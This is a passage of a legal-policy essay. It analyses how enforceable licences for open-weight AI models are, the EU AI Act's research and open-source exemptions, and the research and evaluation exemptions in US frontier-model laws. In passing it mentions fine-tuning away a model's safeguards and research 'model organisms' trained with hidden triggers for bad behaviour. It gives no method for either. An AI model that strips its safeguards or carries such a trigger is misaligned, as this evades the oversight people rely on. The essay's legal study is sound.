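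Revoking the licence is a serious threat only if the user needs one, and they may not if copyright does not protect the weights. Computer-crime law is little help either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the federal hacking statute merely by misusing something they are allowed to access. Someone who fine-tunes away a model's safeguards already has lawful access to the whole file.

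California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of certain systems to put hidden marks in AI-generated content and to require licensees, by contract, to preserve that feature. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but if the weights are open, the licensee's copy would keep working.

### Llama and China's military

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had used Llama. Meta's terms explicitly prohibited such use, and Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged breach as evidence that licences for open weights are hard to enforce.

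If this was a breach, it was about as clear as a breach of a use restriction can be, but Meta was still in a weak legal position. Its copyright claim was doubtful. A contract claim would have depended on whether the researchers had accepted the terms on an official page or got a copy elsewhere. Even a victory in a US court would have been hard to enforce against people working for a foreign military, and no court order could have retrieved the weights.

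Days later Meta gave US national security users permission to use Llama. Meta was free to waive its own terms, but the same military task was now allowed or forbidden depending on whose forces carried it out. A licence is also much less stable than a law, because one company can change the rule within days.

### Enforcement so far

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms. Cost alone does not explain this, because several of the developers are among the world's largest companies. They also had suitable cases, because licences for open image generators almost universally prohibit intimate images made without consent, and people were openly using the models to make such images.

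In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that had used modified open models to produce such images. The city relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it did not have to show that anyone had accepted a licence.

Developers have good reason to avoid a test case. Many trained their models on scraped data, possibly in breach of websites' terms, which makes them unsympathetic plaintiffs. A loss could establish that terms like theirs are unenforceable. Courts do enforce licences for ordinary software, where copyright is not in doubt. Jewitt and colleagues mention *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), in which a French appeal court awarded substantial damages for breaches of a copyleft licence.

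### The supporters' reply

Supporters can accept much of this and still defend the licences. Chae and colleagues argue that the terms can be useful without being enforced in court. A download page can make people acknowledge the restrictions, users can report violations, and a platform such as Hugging Face can remove a model that people have repeatedly misused. They also propose a version of Apache 2.0 that includes the acceptable-use policy, so that the licence and the policy no longer conflict.

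Platform removal is the strongest part of this reply, because a platform can enforce its own rules without settling who owns the weights. Removal would work against someone who advertises a model for making fake nudes, but not against someone who uses an ordinary model privately. The revised licence would give users better notice of the restrictions, but it would not create copyright where none exists.

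Evidence also suggests that people obey terms they could probably ignore. Henderson and Lemley cite research by legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel bound by unenforceable contracts. They add that companies may comply simply to avoid a long lawsuit. Private terms can also forbid some hateful speech that the US Constitution prevents lawmakers from banning.

The people most likely to comply with these restrictions are the ones who cause the least concern. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, once threatened in its terms to pursue users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money. The threat was unlikely to deter a fraudster, but researchers testing whether such models could reproduce protected images complained that it discouraged their work, and Midjourney then dropped the wording.

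Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. A statute against fake intimate images would apply to Ben as well as Ann, whichever copy of the model they had.

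## The EU AI Act's research and open-source exemptions

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has exemptions for research and for open-source releases. A university that publishes its model's weights may lose the research exemption by doing so, and it loses the open-source exemption if the licence limits use to research.

### Placing on the market and putting into service

The Act treats an AI model as a component and an AI system as the working product built around it, such as a chatbot with a user interface. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name. Large language models are mostly regulated as general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform many different tasks.

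A provider can place an AI model or system on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of uploading a model to a public repository for download. A provider can also put a system into service, which means supplying it directly to its first user, or starting to use it itself, for its intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

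### The research exemptions

Article 2(6), the main research exemption, excludes from the Act any AI system or model "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as its "sole purpose", along with its output. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, a law firm's copy of the provision, includes the related recitals, which are numbered paragraphs of the Act's preamble. Recital 25 adds that any other system remains under the Act even if people use it for research, so a laboratory can't exempt an ordinary commercial chatbot by using it that way.

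Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activities before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. A company working on a product can rely on this exemption as much as a university can. It ends at release and never covers testing in real-world conditions.

Article 3(63)'s definition of general-purpose AI models excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 repeats this exclusion but requires those activities to be the "sole purpose". In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, Wernick and Meding (2026) ask how prototyping could ever meet that test. They also doubt whether Article 2(6) covers general-purpose models, since it refers only to "AI models" and the Act seems to give general-purpose models their own exceptions.

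Recital 109 has the most generous wording, which would exempt people who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties of providers, and it doesn't mention release. It isn't binding, because recitals only help to interpret a law. If it were, a university could post a model for research and ignore the rest of the chapter. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a line of judgments from the EU's Court of Justice against using a recital to depart from a law's articles.

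### Why publication can end the exemption

Wernick and Meding, of the University of Tübingen's institute for AI and law, base their argument on the wording of Article 2(6), which mentions developing a model and putting it into service, but not placing it on the market. A researcher who uploads weights to Hugging Face supplies them for use in the EU, even though the download is free. If that counts as placing the model on the market, Article 2(6) does not cover the upload. Article 2(8) and the research clause in Article 3(63) also stop applying on upload, because both cover only the time before release.

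On this reading, Article 2(6) exempts a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research or hands directly to a research partner. Wernick and Meding think this fits badly with machine learning, where major conferences such as NeurIPS encourage researchers to publish code and models with their papers. They attribute the mismatch to how the law was drafted. The EU did not review the Act's effect on academic research when it proposed the law, and early drafts had no research exemption.

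The wording gives their argument some support. Article 2(8) includes both placing on the market and putting into service, while Article 2(6) includes only putting into service, and the omission is hard to dismiss as an accident. However, the Act defines putting into service only for systems, and Article 2(6) applies the term to models too. Under a strict reading, the exemption could never cover a bare file of weights. The lawmakers must have used the phrase loosely, and a court might stretch it to cover publication.

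Wernick and Meding also consider whether publication is part of research. They quote the Oxford dictionary's definition of research as systematic investigation, and note that a researcher can investigate without uploading anything. This is their weakest point, because other scientists often need the weights to check a result, and a court would be unlikely to settle the question with a dictionary definition.

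Some scholars reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. Pistillo quotes a 2023 paper by Hacker and colleagues, who argued that a public release is unlikely to have research as its "sole purpose". Their argument is similar to the problem of identical copies. But the exemption in Article 2(6) appears to depend on the developer's purpose, and a developer can sincerely publish a model for science while knowing that others will use it for other purposes.

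### Whether academic publication is commercial

The best reply to Wernick and Meding, which they discuss at length, is that a university places a model on the market only if it acts commercially. The Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, says to judge this case by case, using factors such as how regularly someone supplies products, what the products are, who makes them and with what intentions. Non-profit organisations can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count. A doctoral student who posts one model alongside a paper looks much like a hobbyist, unlike an institute that releases a new version with industrial partners every few months.

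Wernick and Meding prefer a broad reading of "commercial" that would include professional activity in general. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and names public authorities as possible providers. Many of the systems it treats as high-risk, such as those for policing and border control, belong to public administration. They argue that the Act would lose much of its purpose if it excluded public bodies because they don't trade. They add that the Act's exemption for purely personal, non-professional activity covers people who use AI systems but not providers.

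This reply is weaker than it seems, because the Act can reach public authorities without treating every academic upload as commercial. A border agency that builds a system for its own officers puts it into service, and the definition of putting into service doesn't require commercial activity.

According to a footnote in the Commission's guidelines, the Commission first proposed a lower computing threshold for general-purpose models, partly on the basis of models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research. It then raised the threshold because it considered those models "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". An academic model above the new threshold gets no special treatment, but the change suggests that the Commission did not mean to target university research.

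Wernick and Meding answer three other objections. The first is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of science, so the Act's silence about publication should favour researchers. They reply that the Act already protects that freedom through its exemptions, even though these fit AI research badly. This reply is weak because the Charter ranks above the Act, and a court could use it to choose between two possible readings of the Act.

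Another objection is that the Act is product safety law, which covers finished products and not research. One reply is that an AI system may keep adapting after release, so it may be impossible to say when it is finished. This reply is weaker for a published file of weights, which stays the same until someone modifies it.

The last objection is that some research models are dangerous and the law should restrict their publication. Wernick and Meding partly agree, but they say the Act's duties were designed for manufacturers and are poorly suited to identifying the dangerous cases.

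No court has decided whether the Act applies to a single release by a university with no commercial partner, but the stronger argument seems to be that it doesn't. That argument helps a company's research laboratory very little, even if the laboratory does the same science and publishes at the same conferences.

### "Sole purpose" inside a company

A model that never leaves its developer doesn't raise the problem of publication, but it must still meet the sole-purpose test. Pistillo wrote the memorandum on internal use for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that was concerned about companies privately using their most capable models to build the next ones. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly, taking "specifically" to mean that the developer made the model for research from the outset, and "sole" to exclude any model with a second use. On this reading, the developer must meet both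 conditions when training the model and again when deploying it.

The research must also be scientific, a term the Act doesn't define. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which Article 2(8) exempts only temporarily. To distinguish the two, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats the development of products and production processes separately. This suggests two tests for AI research, its scale and its purpose.

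Pistillo's examples of scientific work include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, so they can study it. Another example is a model that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. Making a company's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented, as would developing a new training method that fixes weaknesses in its current products.

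Pistillo admits that neither test is reliable. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly scientific despite its enormous size. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, scientific research is a much broader category that includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product the next year. The chemical comparison still shows why published weights are an awkward case, because a laboratory can control who handles a substance and how it disposes of the waste, while a developer that publishes weights gives up that control.

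The narrow reading has practical consequences for companies. Under Recital 97, a provider is considered to have placed its general-purpose model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo concludes that the Act probably covers many models the public never sees. The Commission's guidelines partly support this conclusion, because they treat a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights.

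### The open-source exemptions

Article 2(12) also excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, whether or not they are for research. The exclusion doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk, fall under the Act's list of prohibited practices or have transparency duties, as chatbots do. It covers only systems, so a general-purpose model published by itself doesn't qualify.

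For those models, Article 53(2) lifts the duties to keep technical documentation that authorities can request and to give information to companies that want to build the model into their systems. Under Article 54(6), a developer outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. Developers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission explains that these two duties remain because an open licence reveals little about the training data.

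To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must not make money from access. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk.

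### Why a research-only licence fails

The Commission's guidelines list licence terms that disqualify a model from the open-source exemptions, starting with restrictions to non-commercial or research use. Meta's original LLaMA licence would have failed for this reason. Llama 2's licence would also have failed, because the guidelines reject any requirement for a separate licence above a certain number of users. A model that is free for academics but not for businesses fails too, because charging businesses counts as making money from it.

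The licence is the natural place for a developer to say that a model is for research. Saying so might support a claim under Article 2(6), but the developer would certainly lose the relief in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could state scientific research as the intended purpose of what they publish, but warn that this may not be enough for a general-purpose model and that the model would no longer count as open source.

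The Commission's position matches what programmers have long understood open source to mean, which is use for any purpose. Its reasoning is less convincing for the documentation duties. The guidelines justify lifting those duties partly on the grounds that publishing the weights and information about the model already makes it transparent. But outsiders would learn just as much if a university published the same material under a research-only licence.

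The guidelines let developers verify users before a download for safety, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Developers may also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. This is hard to reconcile with another passage, which says the licence should allow use with no restrictions beyond attribution and similar sharing terms. A RAIL licence might qualify if its list of prohibited uses is short and aimed at serious harm. BLOOM's ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime seems acceptable, because such predictions threaten fundamental rights, but a long list of miscellaneous prohibitions would be more doubtful.

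Developers can't use user verification to restrict a model to researchers. The guidelines describe access as a right of "anyone interested", so a developer could probably check applicants' identities but not reject them for working at, say, a bank. The developer may use their personal data only for the model's security. Everyone who passes the check must be free to redistribute the model, so later recipients need not be verified.

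### A university's 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a university trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in its training text. A standard estimate of the computing involved is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10^23 operations used in training, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The university's model used about seven times that many, which is about one-fourteenth of the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The threshold is only a guide. A model that could only transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose however much computing it took, but a language model trained on broad text from the internet almost certainly would.

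While the university keeps the model in the laboratory for research, it has no duties as a provider. It then posts the weights on Hugging Face. If that is a commercial activity, the licence determines which duties apply:

| Duty | Apache 2.0 licence | Research-only licence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes |
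| Representative in the EU, if the university is outside it | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |

The Apache column assumes that the university also publishes the required information about the model and doesn't charge for it. Adding a proportionate ban on, say, attacks on power grids shouldn't change the answers in that column.

In the research-only column, the university has to prepare information for companies that want to build the model into their products, even though the model's licence forbids most of them from doing so.

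If posting the weights is not a commercial activity, the university has none of these duties under either licence. Otherwise, it has at most two duties with Apache 2.0 and four with the research-only licence, or five if it is outside the EU. As far as the Act is concerned, the research-only licence makes sense only if it makes a full exemption much more likely. It might help a little, because the Blue Guide takes the supplier's intentions into account, but so would the university's status and its publication of the model with a paper. A cautious legal department would probably choose Apache 2.0, which permits the commercial use the researchers wanted to prevent.

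The university could instead use an open licence and say on the download page that the model is intended for research. Microsoft's VibeVoice combined a research-only description with the MIT licence. The description wouldn't restrict anyone legally, so the model should keep its open-source status. For the same reason, the description would be weak evidence that research was the sole purpose.

### When a company deploys the same file

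If a company downloads the university's weights and builds a customer-service chatbot, it becomes the provider of an AI system and has to design the chatbot so that people know they are talking to a machine. If it builds a tool that ranks job applicants, the system is high-risk, and much heavier duties will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown. These duties don't depend on which licence the university chose or who the company got the file from.

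The company could also use the weights in its own scientific research. Under Pistillo's reading of Article 2(6), the general-purpose model would probably not be exempt, because the university did not build it specifically for that research. But Pistillo notes that the article refers to systems "or" models, so a research tool built around the model for one scientific project could be exempt even if the model is not.

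Most companies will fine-tune the model first. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which here would be 2.4 × 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning all the weights on a billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^19, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. The company would have to train on some 5 trillion tokens to reach it. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this test. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that it would fall below the threshold, though it is one of the changes that most affects how dangerous a model is.

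It is less clear who is responsible for the underlying model if the university's release wasn't commercial. The company made the first commercial use of the model but didn't develop it. The guidelines cover a similar case, in which a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another firm later sells a product containing it inside the EU. They treat the original developer as the provider unless it clearly excluded use of the model in the EU. Their examples don't settle whether the same approach applies to the university. If it does, a stranger's decision could give the university duties long after it released the model. Otherwise, the model might have no provider, and nobody would have to summarise its training data.

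### Enforcement and fines

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, require providers to reduce risks, order recalls and impose fines, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

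Under Article 101 of the Act, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Yew and colleagues cite a maximum of €35 million, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers AI systems, and applies only to prohibited practices. Wernick and Meding say public bodies such as universities can also be fined. They think research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement, but expect legal departments to discourage publication while the rules are unclear.

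These powers work reasonably well against the university, whose name is on the download page. The Commission can ask for the training records, check the computing estimate and read the licence without having to find out what each downloader is doing. A recall is much less useful once people have copied the file.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so few universities will want to test a different reading.

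### The 2026 amendments and the missing guidance

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those in products such as medical devices. It gave providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial. From the same date, it also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent.

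The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. If the university launched its own public chatbot, the AI Office would generally supervise both the model and the chatbot. If a company built a chatbot on the university's weights, a national authority would usually supervise the company.

The Omnibus left the wording of the research and open-source exemptions unchanged. Wernick and Meding report that the Commission's proposal for it, in late 2025, recognised a need for guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8). The Commission's plans for 2026 mentioned this need too. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, people affected by the law had asked how the two exemptions work in practice, especially in pre-clinical research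 and product development. But the final text sets no duty or deadline for such guidance, though it does for guidelines on other subjects.

No guidance on the research exemptions seems to have appeared by the end of July 2026. On 30 July, Mayer Brown covered new guidance on high-risk systems, general-purpose models and transparency, but mentioned none on these exemptions.

Wernick and Meding want the Commission to say when academic publication triggers the Act, and whether a licence or disclaimer limiting a model to research has any legal effect. Requests from medical researchers prompted the plan for guidance, and guidance written mainly for them could easily leave both questions open.

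## Exemptions in US frontier AI laws

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's, but California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful models. Neither law exempts research as such. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, lifts one duty when a developer shares a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. New York's RAISE Act has the same rule and also exempts the state's universities. Illinois lawmakers also passed a frontier model bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

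### How few research releases the laws reach

Both laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

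The threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The 8-billion-parameter university model in the EU example used about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so it would need about 140 times more computing to qualify. If the university kept the same 15 trillion tokens of training text, its model would need over a trillion parameters:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 15 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^12

Meta's largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train by the same estimate. That is roughly 0.5% of the threshold, so neither state's law would have applied to LLaMA, the best-known research-only release.

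Nobody seems to have published a count of research releases trained with more than 10^26 operations, but there can't be many. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, paired the same threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, far more than most university groups can afford. In practice, the exemptions mainly concern large companies that share models with outside testers.

SB 53 does not exempt universities, and the richest ones take in billions of dollars a year. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would probably count as a large developer under the law's revenue test, while a start-up with an equally powerful model but little revenue would not.

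From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model or developer is covered. Revenue is easier to verify than computing power, and both are easier to verify than purpose. The department does not have to review the definition of "deploy", which contains the evaluation exemption.

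### California's primary-purpose test

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Sharing it "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment. The law does not define "primary", but the word allows for secondary purposes, so an outside tester could presumably publish a paper about the results.

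Much research falls outside this exemption. For example, a chemist who uses the model to look for new drugs is not evaluating the model. A security firm that a developer pays to attack the model is evaluating it, even if its work is not scientific. California therefore avoids the EU's difficulty over what counts as "scientific".

The exemption also saves a developer very little work. The only duty that depends on deployment is to publish a transparency report no later than the release. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer can put all of this in an ordinary model card.

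The other main duties apply whether or not the developer has deployed the model. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Falsely claiming to be sharing a model for evaluation would therefore only delay publishing one document, so developers have little incentive to do it.

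### From five evaluators to a public download

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It first sends the weights to five named evaluators, under contracts that describe the tests, forbid other uses and set a date for deleting the weights. The company can credibly claim that its primary purpose in sharing them is evaluation, so it doesn't yet have to publish a transparency report.

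The company then invites applications and approves 500 people. This could still be one very large evaluation if every applicant had to propose a test of the model and send back the results. But if the licence allows any non-commercial research, as LLaMA's did, many recipients will use the model to study something else. The company's claim that it shared the weights for evaluation is then no longer believable, unless it can show that people got access only to evaluate the model. The statute refers to "a third party", so a court might also consider each recipient separately. In that case, a single applicant who received the weights for ordinary use would be enough to trigger the report.

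Finally, the company posts the weights on Hugging Face with the label "for evaluation". The purpose of sharing the model matters under the statute, and the company may sincerely hope that strangers will test it. But the company is now giving the weights to people it can't identify and hasn't asked to test anything. They can use, modify and copy the model, which is almost exactly how the law describes deployment. The label is even weaker evidence than a signed declaration, because nobody has to sign it.

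The best records would date from before each transfer and include the test plan, the reasons for choosing each recipient, the contract and a log of who received the file. Later records could show what the evaluators found, what the company changed as a result and whether the evaluators deleted their copies. Detailed test results are especially persuasive because few people who wanted the model for something else would bother to produce them. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep any of these records. Its five-year retention rule covers only information that a developer has removed from a published document.

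The company must publish the transparency report with the risk summaries by the third step, or by the second if evaluation was not a condition of access. A large developer that fails to publish can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. A smaller frontier developer must publish a shorter report, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. The law also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but not about why a developer shared a model, so the attorney general would have to bring the case over the missing report rather than the misleading label.

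Incident reporting duties still apply after a developer publishes a model's weights, but they are less effective. Developers must report unauthorised access to the weights, or unauthorised modification of them, if it leads to death or injury. If the licence lets anyone modify the model, a stranger's modification is presumably authorised and so falls outside this category. The developer would still have to report a catastrophe that its model caused, but might never learn that the model was involved.

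### SB 1047's stricter test

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) passed California's legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

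A developer could postpone these assessments only while its use of the model was "exclusively related" to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. This test covered the developer's own use, whereas SB 53's test concerns only third parties. A company would have lost the exemption if it let its staff write ordinary software with a new model, and probably also if an evaluation doubled as work on a customer's product. "Exclusively" is easier to enforce than "primary" because an inspector has to find only one other use, rather than weigh several purposes against each other.

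The bill also applied regardless of purpose once a model became public. Developers had to meet the same duties before making a model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use", so posting the weights for evaluation would have triggered them. The word "foreseeably" might have extended this to some gated releases. At the invented leak rate used for LLaMA, one in a thousand per recipient, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.5% with five evaluators and 39% with 500 applicants. After LLaMA, a developer sending weights to hundreds of people would have had difficulty arguing that a leak was unforeseeable. SB 53 has no equivalent wording.

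The bill's treatment of copies was more controversial. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy of the model, so the developer's duty to take reasonable care extended to copies held by other people. The bill sensibly limited the duty to shut models down to those the developer still controlled. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new model.

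SB 1047 would also have created useful evidence from a source other than the developer. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity and business purpose of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. These records would have been made well before any dispute about the release, but they would not have covered people who later downloaded the weights.

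### New York's university exemption

The original RAISE Act became law on 19 December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). S 8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the Act's text before the Act took effect, and the new version applies from 1 January 2027. It defines "deploy" in the same words as California's law, including the exception for development and evaluation. The company in the example would therefore owe a transparency report at the same step in New York as in California. But New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

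New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are "engaging in academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". An official can easily check accreditation, but the rest of the condition depends on the purpose of the work. A university that sold access to a frontier model would not be exempt for that business. A medical school using such a model to study disease might not be exempt either, because its research isn't about AI models.

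Unlike the EU's exemption for research before release, New York's exemption does not end when a model is published. A New York university that posts weights alongside a paper probably keeps the exemption, if publishing them counts as part of academic research. But Stanford would not qualify, even if it posted an identical model for the same reason and people used the model in New York.

The law separately exempts the Empire AI consortium, a shared computing project for New York's research institutions, and does not require the consortium's activity to be academic research. This exemption may matter more than the one for individual universities, since the consortium is more likely to have enough computing power to reach 10^26 operations.

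| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the exemption covers | Sharing mainly to develop or evaluate the model | The same, plus academic research on AI at New York universities | Use exclusively for training, evaluation or legal compliance |
| Posting weights "for evaluation" | Almost certainly deployment | Almost certainly deployment, but an exempt university may have no duties | Full duties, whatever the purpose |
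| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | For violations causing harm or imminent danger, 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |

California's SB 53 also seeks to help academics through a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the University of California would host if possible. The plan, which depends on funding, must recommend how to choose users and projects. Checking a researcher's purpose makes more sense with a cluster than with published weights, because the cluster's operator could cut off someone who broke the rules.

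### When a company uses a university's model

Suppose a New York university publishes a frontier model, and an insurance company downloads it to answer customers' questions. The university is exempt, and the insurer is not a frontier developer, because that term covers only someone who trained a frontier model or initiated its training. The law therefore doesn't require either of them to publish a transparency report or to report a serious incident involving the chatbot.

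The law is less clear if the insurer fine-tunes the model. It counts the original training towards the model's total computation, so the modified version is still a frontier model. But the definition of a developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used". An insurer that adds a tiny fraction of the original computation has not used 10^26 operations itself, so it probably still isn't a frontier developer. The state office that administers the law could use its rulemaking power to clarify this.

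A company that has trained its own frontier model is already a frontier developer, and frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't require the existing model to be their own. Such a company would therefore have to report on its modified version of the university's model, while the insurer could make the same changes without reporting anything.

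The 2025 text had a condition on transferring the rights to a model. S 8828 repealed the whole earlier article and doesn't include that condition. The closest remaining provision requires large frontier developers to renew a disclosure filing when ownership of a frontier model changes. It wouldn't apply here, because the university is exempt and the insurer isn't a large frontier developer. A public download also doesn't normally transfer ownership, since the university keeps whatever rights it has and gives everyone a licence.

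A company could exploit this gap by paying a university to train a model and publish the weights. The words "initiated the training" might cover a sponsor that commissioned the training and supplied the computers, but probably not one that gave a general research grant.

A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball would close part of the gap by treating anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the new version. An insurer that fine-tuned a university's model would then be responsible for its changes, but the rule would not apply if the insurer ran the model unchanged.

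The gap is less serious than it would have been under the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, because the requirements the university now escapes are mostly paperwork. The earlier version also banned deploying frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

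### The White House exemption for open weights

Press reports in August 2026 said that the White House's framework for testing frontier models exempts American open-weight models, whatever their purpose. A US developer that publishes its weights therefore does not need to claim a research purpose. Officials would only have to determine where a model came from and whether the public can download it.

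The exemption is easy to administer but hard to justify on safety grounds, because it reportedly leaves out open-weight models. These models need testing before release more than hosted ones do, since nobody can recall published weights.

A model's nationality may also be unclear. An American start-up could fine-tune one of Alibaba's Qwen models and publish the result, but most of the training would have taken place in China. If the start-up's nationality is what counts, a foreign model could qualify after minor changes.

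Federal policy has become stricter since those reports. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also reported that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It is unclear whether open-weight models remain exempt.

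### Research in the federal bills

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have imposed duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). That could have displaced both the duties and the exemptions in California's and New York's laws. On 23 July, the two representatives introduced the draft's frontier-oversight provisions as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws, nor do the two main rival bills. A developer that qualified for a state exemption might therefore still have federal duties.

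One of those rivals is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The sponsors published an outline in November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of the draft text on 2 December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions no exemption for research, and neither does Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills.

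The draft SAFE AI Act would require a company to test a model before deploying it internally as well as before releasing it, so a developer could not avoid testing by keeping the weights private. SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer use a new model internally without a transparency report.

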